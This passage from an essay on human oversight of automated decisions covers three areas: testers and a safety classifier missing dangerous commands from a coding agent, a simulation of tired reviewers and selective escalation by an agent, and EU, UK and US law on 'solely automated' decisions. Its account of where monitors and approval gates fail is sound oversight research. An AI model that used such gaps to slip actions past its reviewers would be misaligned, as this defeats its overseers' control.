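| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

The column of commands that the classifier allowed matters most for anyone who wants to keep a person as a second line of defence. Testers caught 6 of those 116, about 5%. Adding their decisions to the classifier's would have raised the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If testers had been as good on these commands as on the others, they would have caught about 17. The commands that fooled the classifier seem to have been harder for people as well. (A reviewer who saw only a few prompts a day might do better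 than the testers did, since they would be less used to approving.)

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed about the same. Testers may have stopped reading as the session went on, or those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. The published figures don't separate the two explanations.

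The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate for developers at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful, and they didn't know the project well enough to notice when a command was out of place. But they knew they were being evaluated, and each encountered a dangerous command within a single session. Ordinary users presumably encounter such commands far less often and may be even less prepared for one.

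The comparison between people and the classifier is more reliable than either number alone because both judged the same commands. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and it gives no false-alarm rates for the experiment. Those rates matter because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

Turan's simulation, in which an agent did best when it escalated only some of its actions, rests on a formula for the reviewer's reliability:

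r(ℓ) = max(r<sub>min</sub>, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far, and r(ℓ) is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action at that point. C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they tire. Each review beyond C lowers r(ℓ) by s, which Turan set at 0.02, until r(ℓ) reaches a floor r<sub>min</sub> of 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 90% at the 30th, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th on.

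A dangerous action can get through because the agent never asks about it, or because the agent asks and the tired reviewer says yes. Turan varied the risk score above which the agent asks, and counted the dangerous actions that got through in either way:

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the agent escalates everything |
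|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, escalating every action is worse than escalating at the best rate, because each action the agent leaves out of the queue lets the reviewer reach the later ones sooner, while less tired.

Asking less often improves safety only if the agent can tell, at least roughly, which questions to drop. Reviewer fatigue alone would not produce this result. If the risk scores were no better than chance, the agent would leave out dangerous actions as often as safe ones, and escalating everything would be best, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model stops 20% of dangerous actions, and nobody stops the ones that the agent doesn't escalate.

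Turan chose the slope and the floor for this simulation without fitting them to data from real reviewers. Turan also points out that real people make mistakes even when fresh, so more dangerous actions would get through than the table shows. Results from Anthropic's testers suggest how many more, since the testers started at about 17% and the simulated reviewer starts at 100%. Lowering the reviewer's reliability by the same factor at every point would let far more dangerous actions through at every escalation rate, but it would not change which rate is best.

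### When people make the result worse

So far the question has been how many errors a person removes. A person who can edit the result can also add errors.

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks did better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used much weaker systems than today's, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

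In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested newer models on professional work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as revising a financial report or interpreting a statistical test. Each participant worked either without AI or with one of 13 language models, chosen at random. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the participant's pay. For tasks that needed no outside tools, the graders also scored answers taken straight from the models.

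| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.52 |
| People with any of the models | about 4.35 |
| Weaker models alone | about 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | about 5 to 6, with the very best above 6 |

Merali found that people improved the output of weak models and worsened that of strong ones, so the assisted work averaged about the same grade whichever model they used. For unassisted answers, by contrast, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model raised the grade by about half a point.

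Vaccaro and co-authors found the same pattern, but their meta-analysis was more favourable to human-AI combinations in tasks that create content, such as writing a report. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning with a similar outcome. Doctors scored 76% with the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

However, Merali's participants used a chatbot while doing the work themselves, rather than deciding whether to approve a finished report. They may not have recognised a better answer when they saw one, and finishing quickly raised their pay per hour. An overseer who can only approve or reject a good report can block it but can't make it average. The result is therefore better evidence about people working closely with AI than about approval gates. It also doesn't cover tasks that required outside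 tools, because Merali left those out of the comparison.

In the knee-scan study, clinicians working with AI were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone. Wang and colleagues asked 40 clinicians to diagnose tears of the anterior cruciate ligament on 200 MRI scans, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart and in random order. The AI displayed its confidence along with its diagnosis. Clinicians were right 87.2% of the time alone and 96.4% with AI, while the AI alone was right in about 91% of cases.

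The published proportions make it possible to split this result by whether the AI was right:

| | Share of cases | Clinicians right without AI | Clinicians right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 91% | 88% | 99% |
| AI was wrong | 9% | 77% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, its answers made clinicians ten points less accurate than they had been alone. On the other cases, which were ten times as common, clinicians gained slightly more than ten points. A clinic that looked only at overall accuracy would have seen a large improvement and missed the drop on the cases the AI got wrong.

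With AI assistance, the clinicians made 290 mistakes. In 132 of them (45.5%), the clinician had given the correct diagnosis without AI but then accepted the AI's wrong one. Wang and colleagues attribute all 132 to automation bias. Some may instead reflect inconsistency between two readings of the same scan, because in about 64 other cases clinicians changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one even though the AI was wrong. The 45.5% is also high partly because AI assistance prevented many other mistakes, leaving a smaller total.

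Whether a person adds quality seems to depend on whether they know something the system doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists performed better when given more information about the patient's situation, but not when given AI predictions. They conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the two sources properly, it is usually best to give a case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. AI assistance has a better record in detection tasks. In a randomised colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, which Sánchez also covers, AI support raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas from 40.4% to 54.8%.

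### Discrimination and false accusations of fraud

Legislators also count on overseers to stop discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether they do with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI that discriminated and others with recommendations from one designed to be fair.

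The overseers were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but not nationality bias. In its summary of the study, the European Commission (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

Even careful, unprejudiced overseers can fail in this way, because discrimination often shows up only as a pattern across many decisions. A single refusal of a woman's loan application may look reasonable, and only a comparison of hundreds of applications reveals that men with similar finances received loans. An auditor with the whole data set can see this pattern, but someone who reviews one file at a time can't. Overseers' own biases are a further problem, and no change to the system's recommendations fully removes them.

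Errors were common in MiDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency began using in 2013 to identify suspected benefit fraud. The state later reviewed the cases and found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the system had made alone were wrong, as Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. Of another 22,589 findings in which a person had played some part, 44% were wrong.

When people were involved, 44% of accusations were false, about half the 85% rate for the system alone. The reviewers may have caught a larger share of the errors than that comparison suggests. If they started with the same mix as the system alone, 85 false accusations and 15 true ones in every 100, and let all the true ones stand, they would have had to reject about 73 of the 85 false ones to reach 44%, a catch rate of 86%. But the cases were not assigned at random. Those that reached a person may have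 differed from the start, in which case the reviewers may have contributed much less.

Either way, nearly 10,000 of the findings with human involvement were false accusations. Even reviewers who catch a high share of errors will miss many when most of the cases they receive are wrong. The agency needed to fix the system or stop using it.

### Green's objections, and whether better design answers them

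Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely.

Green argues that people can't do what human oversight policies require of them. Police officers in London, for example, thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release. Their overrides are also harsher when the defendant is Black.

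Green also argues that such policies do harm even when the overseer makes no difference, because they make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and give its buyers and sellers someone else to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. But the companies and the chief had put the system into use, and the chief had said it was wrong 96% of the time.

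The evidence on reviewers is more mixed than Green's summary of it. Green notes that child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, and the clinicians with the knee scans did better than the research he summarizes would suggest. The argument about false security requires only that people are worse at review than policymakers assume. It is harder to say how often false security leads an agency to adopt an algorithm, because proving it in a particular case would require showing that the agency would have rejected the algorithm without a human overseer.

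Defenders of oversight can reply that most of these reviewers worked under poor conditions, and that better interfaces, training and workload limits should raise the catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest many such measures, including breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and interfaces that ask for the person's own view before showing the system's. Green accepts that some improvement is likely but doubts it can be enough. Organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

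Training has the weakest support. Before the test, Wang and colleagues showed their clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and warned them not to rely on the system completely. The AI still misled them, and none of the 20 interviewed afterwards believed it had. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* concerns doctors who had AI training and could choose whether to consult a language model. Sánchez reports that wrong advice misled AI-trained doctors too. These studies show that training leaves a good part of the problem in place, but they can't show how much worse people would have done without it, because everyone in them was trained.

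Explanations of the system's reasoning are a popular remedy, but they can backfire. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, including wrong ones. Clear warnings of bias may also be hard to give. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy among 572 clinicians in 13 US states. A clinician who sees one patient at a time has little chance of discovering such a bias.

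Interfaces that change what the person sees, or when, look more promising. Green cites experiments showing that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the system's answer can improve joint decisions. This directly counters anchoring, but it takes time because the person does the whole task. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system offers a short list of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the list has only one answer, the system decides alone. Otherwise a person chooses from the list, and in some tasks this made the joint decisions more accurate.

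A system can also withhold its advice when that advice is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues found a range of AI scores in which the AI misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. They estimate that hiding the AI's diagnosis in that range would cut automation bias by 41.7%. They calculated this by replacing the clinicians' assisted answers with their earlier unassisted ones, so no clinician worked with the modified system. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, studied the same idea using a second model to decide which predictions to withhold, and they also conclude that it can improve joint performance. They were particularly concerned with predictions that are less accurate for some groups of patients. Both methods must recognise bad predictions in advance, and they may miss a wrong diagnosis that the AI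 gives with high confidence.

Limiting reviewers' workload to reduce fatigue would probably have prevented few of the missed errors in Anthropic's experiment. Even testers who met the dangerous command early caught it only about 17% of the time, and breaks that kept everyone at that level would have raised the overall catch rate by three or four percentage points. The kind of decision reviewers face may matter more than how tired they are, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of single permission requests.

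*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small set of workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer that the AI tended to misjudge. The workshops didn't measure how many errors participants caught, but this preference fits the case for selective review.

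The reply to Green therefore holds for some designs but has not been shown to hold for most. The better evidence supports giving people fewer, better-chosen decisions and letting them form a view before the machine gives its answer. Users may not welcome this. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people dislike systems that stop them from relying too much on AI.

An organisation can estimate how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors among their normal cases, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. If reviewers catch 50 of 100 planted errors, they probably catch between 40% and 60% of all errors of that kind. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. The organisation also has to tell reviewers how it will use the results, since it could use them to punish slow or unlucky employees.

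Such tests would supply the evidence that Green wants to require from governments. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned human oversight works before using the algorithm. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead unless the public approved.

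## When the law counts a decision as human

Many laws set an organisation's duties by whether a person took part in a decision, and they do so before any harm occurs. Few require the organisation to prove that its reviewers catch errors. If a bank in the EU lets software refuse a loan, then even if the refusal is correct, the bank has duties to the applicant that it would not have if an employee had genuinely made the decision.

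### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies when three conditions are met: an organisation has made a decision about a person, it based the decision solely on automated processing, and the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to predict something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan.

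An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

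If an employee makes the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply. The applicant can still use other GDPR rights, such as the right to see and correct their data, but has no right under this article to have a person reconsider the refusal. This gives companies a reason to put an employee somewhere in the process.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the system's results without influencing them, the decision is still "solely" automated, so one click by an employee is not enough by itself.

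Courts have applied a similar test. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers its software flagged for suspected fraud, and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. A lower court had accepted Uber's argument two years earlier, which suggests that the outcome can depend heavily on the evidence a court demands.

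### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

Often one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the EU had to decide whether Article 22 can apply to an organisation that only calculates the score.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weights it gave to different data as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since it only supplied information to lenders. The regional data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ sued the authority. The administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the Court of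 Justice.

The judges ruled in December 2023. They took the three conditions in turn:

1. **A decision.** The judges read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability that someone will repay.
2. **Solely automated processing.** SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling, so this condition was met without difficulty.
3. **A significant effect.** According to the Wiesbaden court, a lender that received a low score refused the loan in almost every case. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly, even though the lender sent the refusal.

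The judges concluded that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. They were concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted, the applicant could not get an explanation of the score from either company. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it had not made a decision, and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. They also confirmed that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so it applies even if the applicant never invokes it.

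Under this ruling, having an employee at the end of the process doesn't necessarily make the decision human. A loan officer may have full authority to approve an applicant with a low score, but if the bank's officers almost never do so, SCHUFA has already made the decision for the purposes of Article 22. The judges did not define "strongly". A bank that refuses 98% of low scorers almost certainly relies strongly on the score, but it is far less clear whether a bank that refuses 60% does.

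The classification also affects what applicants can find out, because the GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. In a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that the person is entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that providing a complex formula is not enough.

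### Is Article 22 about to change?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of cases in which organisations may make them. The three exceptions would stay, but a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision instead. Under the current text, a lender could hardly ever use the contract exception on a strict reading of "necessary", because a person could make almost any loan decision.

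EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's data protection authorities adopted a joint opinion on the package on 11 February 2026 (EDPB and EDPS, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026). They want to keep the prohibition in principle, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas (*EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*).

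The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have taken a middle position. Their first draft appeared to drop the Commission's restructuring, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft dated 22 June, in the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept both the right not to be subject to such decisions and the Commission's clarification about contracts.

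The Council agreed on its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that talks can start only once the European Parliament has settled its own. On 17 November, the *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as plans. For now, Article 22 applies in its original form.

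### The UK's definition of meaningful involvement

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has already replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. The provision has been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

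The definition puts into statute roughly what the EU guidelines had already said, but it matters less now because UK organisations may generally make significant decisions by machine alone. The main restriction is that decisions using sensitive data, such as health data, need explicit consent or a specific legal basis. For other significant automated decisions, the organisation must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

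A UK lender can therefore choose between meaningful human review of every application before the decision and review afterwards for applicants who ask. The second option will usually be much cheaper. If 5% of 10,000 applicants asked for a review, the lender would need 500 reviews instead of 10,000. Review on request may also be better for applicants, since the reviewer would have fewer cases and a specific complaint to examine. But people who don't know they can ask, or who give up, would get no review.

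"Meaningful" remains vague, but ministers can specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that certain kinds of involvement do or don't count. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report written with the law firm Shoosmiths for public bodies in London, advises that review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent". It also says that many automated decisions outside the special rules still need human review under wider data protection law or public-sector rules.

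The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore seem to count as human even if an officer could have rejected the result but never looked at it. The ordinary UK test depends on a person's involvement in taking the decision, so an unused opportunity should not be enough.

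### How the AI Act divides the work

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its purpose, such as credit scoring, recruitment or medical diagnosis. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, and adding a person usually doesn't take a system out of that category.

Article 6(3) exempts systems that don't materially influence decisions from the high-risk category. For example, the exception could cover software that a bank uses to look for unusual patterns in loan officers' completed assessments, provided the software isn't meant to replace or influence those assessments without proper human review. Systems that profile people can't use the exception, so a credit-scoring system remains high-risk however carefully an officer reviews its scores. Providers that rely on the exception must still register the system in an EU database, as the law firm Cooley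 notes.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in policing and border control.

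Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the July 2026 amendments kept this requirement but relaxed the Act's general duty to train staff in using AI.

The division makes sense because each organisation controls things the other can't. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that marks bleeding on head scans. The hospital can't redesign the screen, and the provider can't decide how many scans each radiologist reads in an hour. If the tool hides information a radiologist would need to question it, the provider has probably breached Article 14. If the tool is well designed but the hospital gives its radiologist ten seconds per scan, the hospital is at fault.

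Articles 14 and 26 cover much of what Sterz and colleagues think an effective overseer needs. Article 14 mostly covers the power to intervene and access to information, and Article 26 adds authority and support. Neither sets a minimum rate for catching errors or a maximum workload. The duty on automation bias may achieve little by itself, since a warning did not protect the clinicians in the knee-scan study from it.

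Most of these duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards were not ready. Cooley lists these dates:

| Duties | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 50 transparency duties for new systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring or recruitment tools | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
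| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

A provider that lawfully put a type and model of system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as its design doesn't change materially. A lender could therefore be using a credit-scoring system in 2029 that the provider never had to design for human oversight under Article 14. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to the lender's decisions.

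### Labels on AI-written text

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. It doesn't have to disclose this if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper whose editor checks an AI-written report on an election can publish it without a label, but a website that posts such reports automatically must label them, even if its owner accepts responsibility for them.

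The exemption makes some sense because newspaper readers rely on the editors whether a journalist or a machine wrote the first draft, and they can complain to the publisher about errors. But the exemption doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. An editor who skims 200 articles a day could claim it as easily as one who checks every fact in five articles. The editor's review also doesn't affect AI providers' duty to mark generated content in a form that software can detect.

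### US rules for medicine, insurance and lending

The US has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Human involvement matters under narrower laws, which use it in different ways.

The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 federal law, excludes some software for clinicians from the definition of a medical device. Developers of excluded software avoid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for medical devices. To qualify, software that gives a clinician recommendations must, among other things, let the clinician "independently review the basis" for them, and the developer must not intend the clinician to rely primarily on them.

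For example, software that suggests a drug may qualify if it shows the patient's test results and the guideline behind the suggestion. The tool that marks bleeding on head scans can't qualify, even if a radiologist checks every mark, because the exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. In January 2026, the FDA also revised its guidance to be more lenient towards some software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options.

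The exclusion depends on how the developer designs the software and intends it to be used. Clinicians must be able to examine the basis for a recommendation, but the software doesn't become a medical device when they skip this step. This is practical for developers, who can't monitor every consultation, but it means the exclusion isn't evidence that clinicians actually review the recommendations.

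Several states regulate health insurers more directly. Since January 2025, California has barred AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that decision. A similar Arizona law, which took effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to review such denials individually and use independent medical judgment. Insurers in these states can't simply automate these denials and offer an appeal, as a UK lender can.

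Colorado's 2024 AI law made it harder for companies to avoid regulation by adding a human reviewer. It covered systems that made important decisions, such as those about loans or jobs, or were a "substantial factor" in them. A system whose score strongly influenced a loan officer would have been covered even if the officer was meaningfully involved in the decision. Applicants could appeal an adverse decision and have a person review it where technically feasible. Lawmakers postponed the law from February to June 2026 and have continued to rework it, so the 2024 text illustrates this approach but may not reflect a lender's current duties.

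### Cigna and the one-second review

When the law requires a doctor's decision, the insurer has an incentive to get it as cheaply as possible. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which flagged claims where the diagnosis wasn't one Cigna accepted for the treatment. According to ProPublica, doctors then signed off on the denials in batches, without opening patients' files.

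At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. If a doctor's time cost $150 an hour (an invented figure), the longer reviews would raise the total cost from $15,000 to $3.75 million. An insurer that only needs a doctor's name on the denial has no financial reason to pay for the longer review, unless it expects a court or regulator to examine the review itself.

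Cigna disputes this account. It describes PxDx as a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and points out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop patients from receiving care. If the only question is whether two codes match, even a careful doctor may have little to add. But patients who sued Cigna in July 2023 argue that California law required it to examine claims individually, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) also claims benefits under the federal law on employer benefit plans.

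The court let the case go ahead, as the insurance broker NFP notes in *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*, but Cigna has since won part of it. The judge found that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, and rejected some other claims as too late. A denial letter may carry a doctor's name without showing how the doctor reached the decision, so a patient can sue without knowing whether the disputed process was used on their claim.

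Two plaintiffs remain. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that the two sides filed in August. Under their proposed schedule, the plaintiffs would ask the court in October 2026 to let the case proceed as a class action, and the last brief would be due in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the denials that ProPublica described. Another class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. Neither court has yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were real.

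### How to tell real review from token review

Review time is the easiest evidence to collect. Very short times are the most informative, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Long times prove less, because a reviewer may leave a file open while doing something else. The time needed also depends on the decision. Ten seconds may be enough to confirm that an invoice is a duplicate, but not to judge whether a patient needs an operation. A regulator could time a few careful reviewers on a sample of cases and compare the company's usual times with theirs.

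The override rate is harder to interpret, because a high rate doesn't prove that the review is good, and a good reviewer of a good system will rarely override it. Suppose 1% of a system's decisions are wrong and the reviewer catches half of the errors. That reviewer would override one decision in 200 on average. The chance of no overrides in 100 decisions would be 61%, so a short record without overrides means little. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance falls below 1%, and a record without overrides would be good evidence that the reviewer catches fewer than half of the errors or that the system makes fewer than expected. An independent audit of the same decisions could show which.

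Authority depends partly on written rules, such as whether the loan officer can approve an applicant whom the system rejected or can only send the file to a manager. It also depends on practice, because an officer with formal authority may have to write a justification when they override the system but not when they follow it, or may lose a bonus if an applicant they approved doesn't repay. These pressures won't appear in job descriptions, so an investigator should look at targets and disciplinary records, and talk to reviewers.

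The last kind of evidence is what the reviewer could see and what they opened. A bank employee who receives only a SCHUFA score has no basis for disagreeing with it. If the employee also has bank statements and the applicant's explanation of a missed payment, a log can show whether they opened those documents, but not whether they thought about them.

A company can fake any one of these fairly easily, for example by disabling the approval button for 30 seconds or setting a quota of overrides. Faking all four together is harder, especially if a regulator also tests reviewers with planted errors. I expect access to information to be the most useful place to start, because a reviewer who never saw the relevant facts can't have exercised judgment about them.

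The result may depend on who has to produce the evidence. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to show that it complies with the regulation's basic principles, so a regulator can ask a bank for evidence of what its reviewers do. In the Cigna case, by contrast, the plaintiffs have spent years obtaining documents from the company. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but that may be too short for an applicant who learns about the automated system only later.

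### The case against adding a person

Lawmakers often add a person to an algorithmic decision because they know that algorithms make certain mistakes. But the combination may have the weaknesses of both, and it has problems of its own, such as automation bias and lost skills. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses the term "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", for the assumption that a person and a machine together will be as fast as the machine and still notice the unusual circumstances it misses.

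Crootof and colleagues criticise regulators for putting people into AI systems carelessly, but they don't argue for removing people. The three law professors disagree about how useful algorithms are and take no joint position on which decisions should be automated. They recommend regulating the whole system, including its technology, staff and organisation, and use railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples. Nuclear regulators, for instance, deal with a reactor's instruments, alarms, training and shifts as well as requiring an operator in the control room.

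They also want lawmakers to specify the human's role, which could be to correct errors, explain a decision, treat the applicant with dignity, take responsibility, or slow the process down. These roles need different people and different working conditions. An employee who listens to a rejected applicant may satisfy the applicant's wish to be heard but be unable to find a flaw in the score, which might take a statistician who never speaks to applicants. Article 22 gives people a right to human intervention but doesn't specify which role the human should fill, so a company can comply without solving the problem that led someone to complain.

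Crootof and colleagues use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The final Act is better in at least one respect, because Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers training, authority and support. This requirement, together with the provider's duties on risk management and design, brings the Act closer to regulating the whole human-AI system. But the Act doesn't require anyone to measure how well the overseer and the AI perform together, so a deployer could comply with much of it on paper while its overseers catch only 10% of the AI's errors.

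The best defence of these rules is that, under the stricter ones, a loan applicant has some protection whether the lender's human review is real or token. If it is real, the applicant gets a decision from someone who could have changed it. If it is token, the law treats the decision as automated, and the applicant has a right to information and to human intervention. A lender that pretends to review applications also risks a fine, even if no one proves a financial loss. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain automated refusals of credit card applications properly.

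The rules are also quicker to introduce than regulating each system in full. EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties partly because the technical standards were late, whereas the GDPR has applied to lenders, employers and taxi apps since 2018. Writing separate standards for each would have taken years, and they would have needed updating as the technology changed. A general right to reach a person with authority is a crude safeguard, but it can help with failures that no standard anticipated.

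This defence works only if regulators and courts examine what reviewers do. It is strong for Article 22 as the Court of Justice reads it, and for the ordinary UK test. It is much weaker for the UK's intelligence-service test, which seems to be met if a reviewer has an opportunity to act, even if they don't use it. It is also much weaker for the editorial exemption in the AI Act, which has no explicit standard of review. The defence can't justify relying on reviewers to make a system as bad as MiDAS safe.

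## Who is liable after harm when a person approved the decision

Data protection law and the AI Act apply before anyone suffers harm. Afterwards, courts decide who compensates the victim. The victim can usually sue the person who approved the decision as well as everyone they could already sue, and the reviewer's employer pays. Many people believe that the reviewer takes over the liability, which is mostly wrong. *Better together*, an article on human oversight and fairness under the AI Act, identifies a related argument for oversight, that assigning it to people creates accountability because an AI system can't be liable.

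### A wrong drug dose, with and without a doctor

Suppose a hospital run by an English NHS trust uses software to calculate doses of a blood thinner. The software ignores a test result showing that a patient's kidneys are failing, and calculates twice the safe dose. The patient has a brain haemorrhage and can no longer work. A court would value the injury at £300,000. In one version, the software sends the dose straight to a pump. In the other, a doctor on the hospital's staff has to approve each dose, and approves this one.

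English courts have decided very few cases about AI, so the best guide is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026, by Lavy and colleagues. The final version has a discussion of hospitals' duties that the consultation draft lacked, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026).

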